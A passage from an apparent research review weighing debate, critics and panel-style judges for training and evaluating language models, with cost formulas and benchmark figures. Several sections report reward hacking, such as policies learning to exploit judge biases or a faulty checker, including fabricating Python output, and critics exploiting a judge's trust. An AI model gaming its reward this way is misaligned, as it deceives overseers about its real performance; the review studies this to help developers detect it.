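Self-debate training seems to improve the model's answers both after an exchange and when it works alone, but it also uses more computation because the model writes and learns from a second set of solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the training with Qwen3-4B for 125 steps instead of 200, which used less computation than the baseline. The agents still scored 55.8% after an exchange, compared with 52.9% for the baseline, but the vote over their first answers scored 51.8%, a point below the baseline. So the training taught the model to use other answers, but the improvement in its own first answers may have come from the extra computation.

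The last column suggests that the exchange isn't needed even after this training. It gives a vote over 32 answers, or over four on the largest of the problem sets, and this vote beats the exchange for all three models. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, five agents that write long solutions to short problems and revise them once use about as many tokens as 30 separate answers, so the costs are similar. (The two tests used different software, so small differences may not mean much.)

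The skill also transferred poorly to reward labelling. On the HH-RLHF preference pairs, agents trained on mathematics in this way agreed with the human choice 48.9% of the time after an exchange, which is better than the baseline's 40.9% but no better than chance.

### One judge that writes out a panel's discussion

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the most direct attempt to replace a panel of judges with a single model. Several strong models evaluated 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which a person had already chosen the better one. The models gave separate verdicts, discussed any disagreement, and left the decision to a final judge if they still disagreed. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the person's, and used them to train Qwen3-14B to write such discussions itself. To judge a new pair, Qwen3-14B writes every panelist's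 part and then the verdict. By the definition in *PACE*, this is longer thinking rather than communication, because the model reads only its own output.

Unlike most work of this kind, the study includes controls that start from the same model:

| Training material | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One evaluator's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
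| Separate evaluations and a vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Panel discussion | 89.5% | 83.8% |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style. Training on discussions beat training on votes there by 5.2 points, or about 200 pairs, which is far too many to be chance. The difference on RewardBench is only about 31 pairs. The RM-Bench result is the best evidence that deliberation can supply training material that a vote doesn't.

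The benefit may still come from something other than disagreement. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that writes out a discussion produces more text than one that reasons alone, and they did not give the other judges the same number of tokens. The teachers may also have differed. The panel's models had 260 billion parameters in total, while the published example of single-model reasoning comes from an unspecified Qwen model.

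After further training with reinforcement learning, the small judge scored 91.3% on RewardBench, compared with 94.5% for the full panel. This closed about 60% of the gap between the untrained judge and the panel, and the trained judge took half as long per verdict as the panel. But the reinforcement learning also used the human labels, and no judge that reasons alone received the same training.

Qian and colleagues also argue that the written discussions are real deliberation. When a panelist changes its vote on RewardBench, the final verdict is right 91.0% of the time, which they compare with 50% for random changes. The judge is right 91.3% of the time overall, however, so a change of vote says little about whether the discussion helped. (Pairs that divide the panelists are probably harder than average, which makes the figure somewhat more impressive than it looks.)

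Training on panel discussions can pass on faulty reasoning. In one published discussion, the panel compared two programs that repeatedly subtract a number plus a power of two from a starting value and count the steps needed to reach zero. The first program lacks a necessary check. When both inputs are 1, it returns an answer of one step, although every step subtracts at least 2. One panelist initially preferred this program. Another objected that it mishandled negative numbers, although the program excludes them. The first panelist accepted this false objection along with a correct one about the missing check, and the panel reached the right verdict. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep this discussion, and a judge trained on it learns to accept a confident false claim.

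That would matter if a policy were trained against the judge, which Qian and colleagues did not test. The judge's weights are fixed after training, so the critics it simulates don't change either. If Kenton and colleagues are right about fixed sources of reward, a distilled panel may keep deliberation's accuracy on ordinary answers but lose the protection that a critic gives during training.

### Negotiating where no answer is correct

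Conflicts of values have no answer key, so neither a vote nor a debate can be right or wrong in the sense used above. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating. Two copies of the model, only one of which was being trained, received opposing aims, such as keeping costs down and buying the best, and negotiated for up to seven turns. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed, then scored a summary of the agreement from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that ended without agreement received no reward.

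GPT-5.2 compared the answers of the resulting model, the negotiator, with those of other models on 100 new dilemmas. A preference counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. GPT-5.2 judged the negotiator better at resolving the conflict than a model trained alone in 68% to 73% of the counted cases, depending on how the models sampled their answers. The model trained alone is a weak baseline, because it was trained on open-ended questions instead of dilemmas and also lost to the untrained model. Against the untrained model, the negotiator won 57% to 63% of the counted cases, and the lower figure varied by about 10 points between runs. On Collective Agency itself, the negotiator tied with the model trained alone on the dilemmas and lost to it on open-ended questions.

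These scores show that training moved the answers towards what GPT-5.2 prefers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, so the gain isn't merely from exploiting the quirks of the model that judges the answers, although two models from one company may well favor similar answers. The scores can't show that the agreements are fair or that people on either side would accept them. Reward hacking would also be hard to notice, because there are no correct verdicts to check the judge against.

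The reward encourages the model to settle quickly, because any agreement scores at least as high as no agreement. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that this may reflect premature compromise.

In one of the paper's examples, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. The negotiator's answer is to encourage the client to come forward, on the grounds that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". GPT-5.2 preferred this to the untrained model's answer, partly because the untrained model's answer overpromised exoneration and left too much to the client, but both criticisms apply equally to the negotiator's answer.

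Scores from a model could still show whether the negotiation itself matters if they were compared against a fair control. For example, one model could be trained on the same dilemmas, with the same reward and number of tokens, while writing both sides of the argument itself. To find out whether the agreements are good, the researchers would need to ask people who hold the opposing views.

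## When deliberation is worth its cost

A critic is worth adding if it leads to a better policy than using the same compute on a single judge. More labels from the same judge can make up for random errors, so in that case the critic has to use less compute than those labels would. But if the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors, training on more of that judge's labels only reinforces the exploitation.

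### What a critic costs

In Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, the critic has to write a critique of every solution that the judge scores. The word limit saves little compute, because the critic can reason privately at any length before it writes. Reading the critiques takes comparatively little compute. The judge reads a 100-word critique eight times, which adds 800 words per solution, while its own eight evaluations totaled about 24,000 words early in the baseline run and 4,000 late in it.

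When the critic is also trained, the policy gets only half of each batch and a quarter of the learning rate, so it needs more steps to reach its best accuracy. Sharing weights may also make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, while separate weights would double the memory. A developer who only adds a prompted critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, avoids these problems.

Suppose that writing a solution takes 10 units of compute, writing a critique 6, and the judge's votes 2. Each label then takes 12 units without a critic and 18 with an untrained one. If the critic trains too, each solution used for training also requires one practice critique and the votes on it, which brings the total to 26. If the lower learning rate means four times as many steps, the total is 104.

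### Random errors

A judge's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Youden's $J$, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then measures the useful signal. Dividing by $J$ corrects for the errors but also multiplies the random variation by $1/J$, so a learner needs $1/J^2$ times as many labels to average it out.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) derives a bound of this form for learning from pairwise comparisons. If each comparison is wrong with probability $\rho$, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. When both kinds of error are equally likely, $1-2\rho$ equals $J$. The proof builds on *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, which also covers unequal error rates.

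By this rule, a critic that raises $J$ from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of $(0.5/0.4)^2 \approx 1.56$. If it raises the cost per label by more than that, buying more labels from the judge alone is the better choice. (The extra labels have to be for new answers, not more votes on the same ones.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, arrive at a smaller saving. They model reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

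$$\dot p = -\epsilon\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The number of training steps therefore grows roughly as $1/J$, and raising $J$ from 0.4 to 0.5 saves a factor of only 1.25. The difference arises because Rad and colleagues calculate the average course of training, as if each batch were large enough for the random errors to cancel out. With small batches, the $1/J^2$ rule is probably closer.

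In the illustration, a critic that starts from a $J$ of 0.4 has to raise it to at least these values to pay for itself:

| Critic | Cost relative to judge alone | $J$ needed under $1/J^2$ | $J$ needed under $1/J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Trained, same learning rate | 2.2 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Trained, quarter of the learning rate | 8.7 | 1.18 | 3.47 |

$J$ cannot exceed 1, so if the judge's errors were random, the critic in the last row would not be worth its cost at any $J$. At similar prices, the case for debate training depends on the judge making errors that the policy can exploit.

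An untrained critic can do much better than the illustration assumes. In Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pairing, one critique cut the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and slightly raised its acceptance of right ones. Together with the published scores, these changes imply that $J$ rose from about 0.29 to 0.65, which is worth about five times as many labels under the $1/J^2$ rule. With the simpler judge prompt, the estimate falls to about twice as many. Changing a prompt costs almost nothing, so a developer should try that before paying for a critic.

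Even for random errors, $J$ is only a rough guide. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites programming experiments by Rad and colleagues in which the final score was 20.8 without errors. At a $J$ of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. This slightly favors critics, which mostly reduce wrong acceptances. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although the resulting $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

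Random errors can also be corrected with less compute than deliberation takes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses held-out data to estimate how often the reward is wrong in each direction, then corrects the training updates accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. The method needs some labelled answers, but measuring $J$ needs them too.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

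In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python code it could not run and make up the output.

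Egashira and colleagues point out that training can collapse even if wrong acceptances are very rare at the start. A judge with such a flaw would begin with a $J$ close to 1, so the calculation above would give no reason to add a critic. More labels wouldn't help either, because every accepted answer containing the word makes the next one more likely.

Some systematic errors are less dangerous than this, depending on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, the policy learned to avoid the mark and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of incomplete program tests that raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors help training.

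A critic's value against exploitable errors depends on how long training runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases deliberately built into judges after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, half of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, most of them into empty answers within about 170 steps. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking came sooner when they trained on a fifth of the problems. If a run ends before hacking starts, the critic has no hacking to prevent, and the comparison of label costs applies again.

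For longer runs, the critic competes with other ways to limit the damage:

- **Stopping early.** In the earlier example of a policy that becomes more persuasive, $J$ falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Two checks of 200 labelled answers each would reveal this, because the drop is almost four times its standard error. A developer who can afford such checks can stop the baseline near its peak. In the DeepMind runs, debate's advantage would then have been about two percentage points.
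- **Using true labels some of the time.** In Egashira and colleagues' tasks, using a correct checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required it on every second step.
- **Repairing the judge.** One team fine-tuned a judge to resist the tricks that they had found, which prevented all eight of the collapses that wrong acceptances had caused. But a new search found other tricks that still fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

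A repaired judge stops changing again once training resumes, so a critic that keeps learning may still be worth the extra resources in a long training run. No experiment has compared the two using equal resources.

### When to stop adding debaters

For models that know different things, Young gives a rule for how many to include. If the group's score is $K$ and a new debater's private knowledge is worth $\eta$, the debater adds about $\eta^2/2K$. If each new debater costs $c$, in the same units as the score, the group should stop growing once

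$$K \ge \frac{\eta^2}{2c}$$

In the earlier example with $K = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a second model adds about 0.006. At a cost of 0.01, the threshold is 0.5, so the first model should work alone. At a cost of 0.005, the threshold is 1, so every further debater that brings as much new knowledge is worth adding until the score reaches 1, which takes 36 of them.

The rule assumes that $\eta$ is small compared with $K$, that quality corresponds to a single direction, and that all models represent answers in the same space. It also assumes that the debaters play optimally before a perfect judge. Setting $c$ is also difficult, because a developer has to decide how much compute a given improvement in the score is worth.

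Contrary to another of Young's claims, gains can increase from one debater to the next even if the most informative model always goes first. Suppose that quality points along (0, 1), one model's answers lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0.1), and another's lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0). The first model scores 0.1 alone and the second scores 0, but together they span the plane and score 1. A developer who expected the second model to add less than the first would have stopped too soon.

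For copies of one model, $\eta$ is zero, so under the rule, adding a debater is never worthwhile, however little compute it takes. The rule may help in choosing a group of specialist models, but not in deciding whether a weak judge needs a critic, because it assumes a perfect judge.

### Tests to run before paying

A developer can test much of this on a sample of labelled answers before training anything. The sample should come from the strongest policy available, or consist of the answers the judge rates highest among many attempts, because judges tend to do worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

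The cheapest test is whether the critic classifies these answers better than the judge does alone, since debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges only when the critic was the better classifier. The test needs a fairly large sample, because even with 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for Gemini's 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points. If the critic does better and training will not reward it for winning, the developer should also try using its verdict directly as the label, which saves the cost of the judge.

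It is harder to measure whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 51 to 89 transcripts in each group, so their results are uncertain by 10 to 13 percentage points either way. A more direct test would attach false objections to correct solutions and count how many the judge rejects. A judge that normally accepts 90% of correct solutions but only 50% after a false objection is relying on the critic's honesty, and a critic trained to win will exploit that.

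The critic should also be compared with a judge that has had enough time to think. The developer can raise the judge's thinking budget until $J$ stops improving, and only then add a critic. In Tran and Kiela's question-answering tests, a single model gained less than one point from budgets above 1,000 tokens, but judging a long proof may take far more. If $J$ is still improving when the judge has used as much extra compute as a critique would need, longer thinking is the simpler option.

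None of these tests shows when hacking will begin. To find out, the developer needs to run a short pilot without a critic and have a few hundred of the policy's answers labelled at intervals. If $J$ stays stable over the planned length of training, an ordinary judge is probably enough. If $J$ falls while the reward rises, that is the best reason to pay for debate training, even though its cost per label looks high.

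### Use by AI companies

Elasky and colleagues say that developers currently rely largely on expert labels, ratings from language models, or both for tasks that a program cannot check, and cite the technical reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Kenton and colleagues present their debate runs as an early step in research, and do not report using the method to train a released model. They note that a developer who already had the correct answers would train on those instead. They expect debate to be most useful for tasks such as summarising long documents and open-ended research, but have not yet tested it on them.
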